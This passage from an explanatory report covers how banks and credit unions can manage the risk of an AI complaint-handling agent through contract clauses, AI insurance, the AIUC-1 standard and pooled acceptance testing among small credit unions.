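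GSA gave way on other points after industry objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June draft. The critics disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and feared that it would exclude open-source AI. The final clause mostly drops that phrase and relaxes some requirements for fully open models. Private buyers can copy its provisions on notice and testing without taking on these political disputes.

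### Insurance and standards for agents

Insurance can cover the bank's losses above the vendor's liability cap. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. For such a policy, the bank would need a reliable record of how well the agent worked at the start, which an acceptance test provides.

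Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A bank that assumes its existing policy covers the agent may find that the renewed policy excludes it.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million in a typical year and seldom more than $20 million. If one fault in a shared model causes them all, the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the $1 billion payout.

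Some insurers want an independent check on an agent before they cover it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025, with audits and insurance based on it. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society, and requires technical tests of the agent. Those tests make it more relevant to the bank than a certificate for the vendor's management procedures. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a good reason to test carefully, but a company that earns money from both certificates and policies also has a reason to approve customers. Standards for agents are still new, and meeting one doesn't show how an agent will handle the bank's own complaints.

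### What small customers can do

A credit union that receives 600 complaints a year has no data scientists and little influence over a vendor. Its terms may be even worse if it buys an ordinary consumer subscription. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit (2026) examined six generative AI services and found that all of them disclaimed any assurance of quality or availability, even to paying customers.

Much of the process above is too expensive for such a customer, and regulators don't expect all of it. The Federal Reserve's guidance mostly leaves out banks with $30 billion or less in assets. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that community banks don't have to validate their models every year. Lighter requirements save these banks money but don't give them any more information about the product.

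Unlike the large bank, the credit union can have a person read every draft. If checking a draft takes ten minutes, reviewing all 600 replies takes 100 hours a year. The agent will save less time this way, and tired staff may approve bad drafts, but the credit union doesn't have to prove that serious failures are rarer than one in 200 before it starts using the agent. It can also leave the refund tool switched off.

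Small customers that want to let the agent reply alone could pool their tests. Twenty credit unions that contribute 80 complaints each would have 1,600 cases, enough for the longest test in the table above. Each would spend about 13 hours on review instead of 260. They could run the cases on their own systems and share only the results, so no complaint would have to leave the institution that received it. A trade association could organize the test, keep the cases secret from vendors and repeat the test when the model changes. It could also negotiate for the whole group, which a vendor would find harder to ignore than one credit union.

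A pooled result applies only if the members use the same product with the same settings, and it can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the agent fails in 2.5% of cases at a credit union where many members write in Spanish, and never fails anywhere else. That credit union's 80 cases would add about two failures to the pool, and the agent would usually pass, even though its failure rate there is five times the limit. The organizer should report results by language and type of complaint as well as the total, and each member should add its own cases of kinds that the pool doesn't represent.
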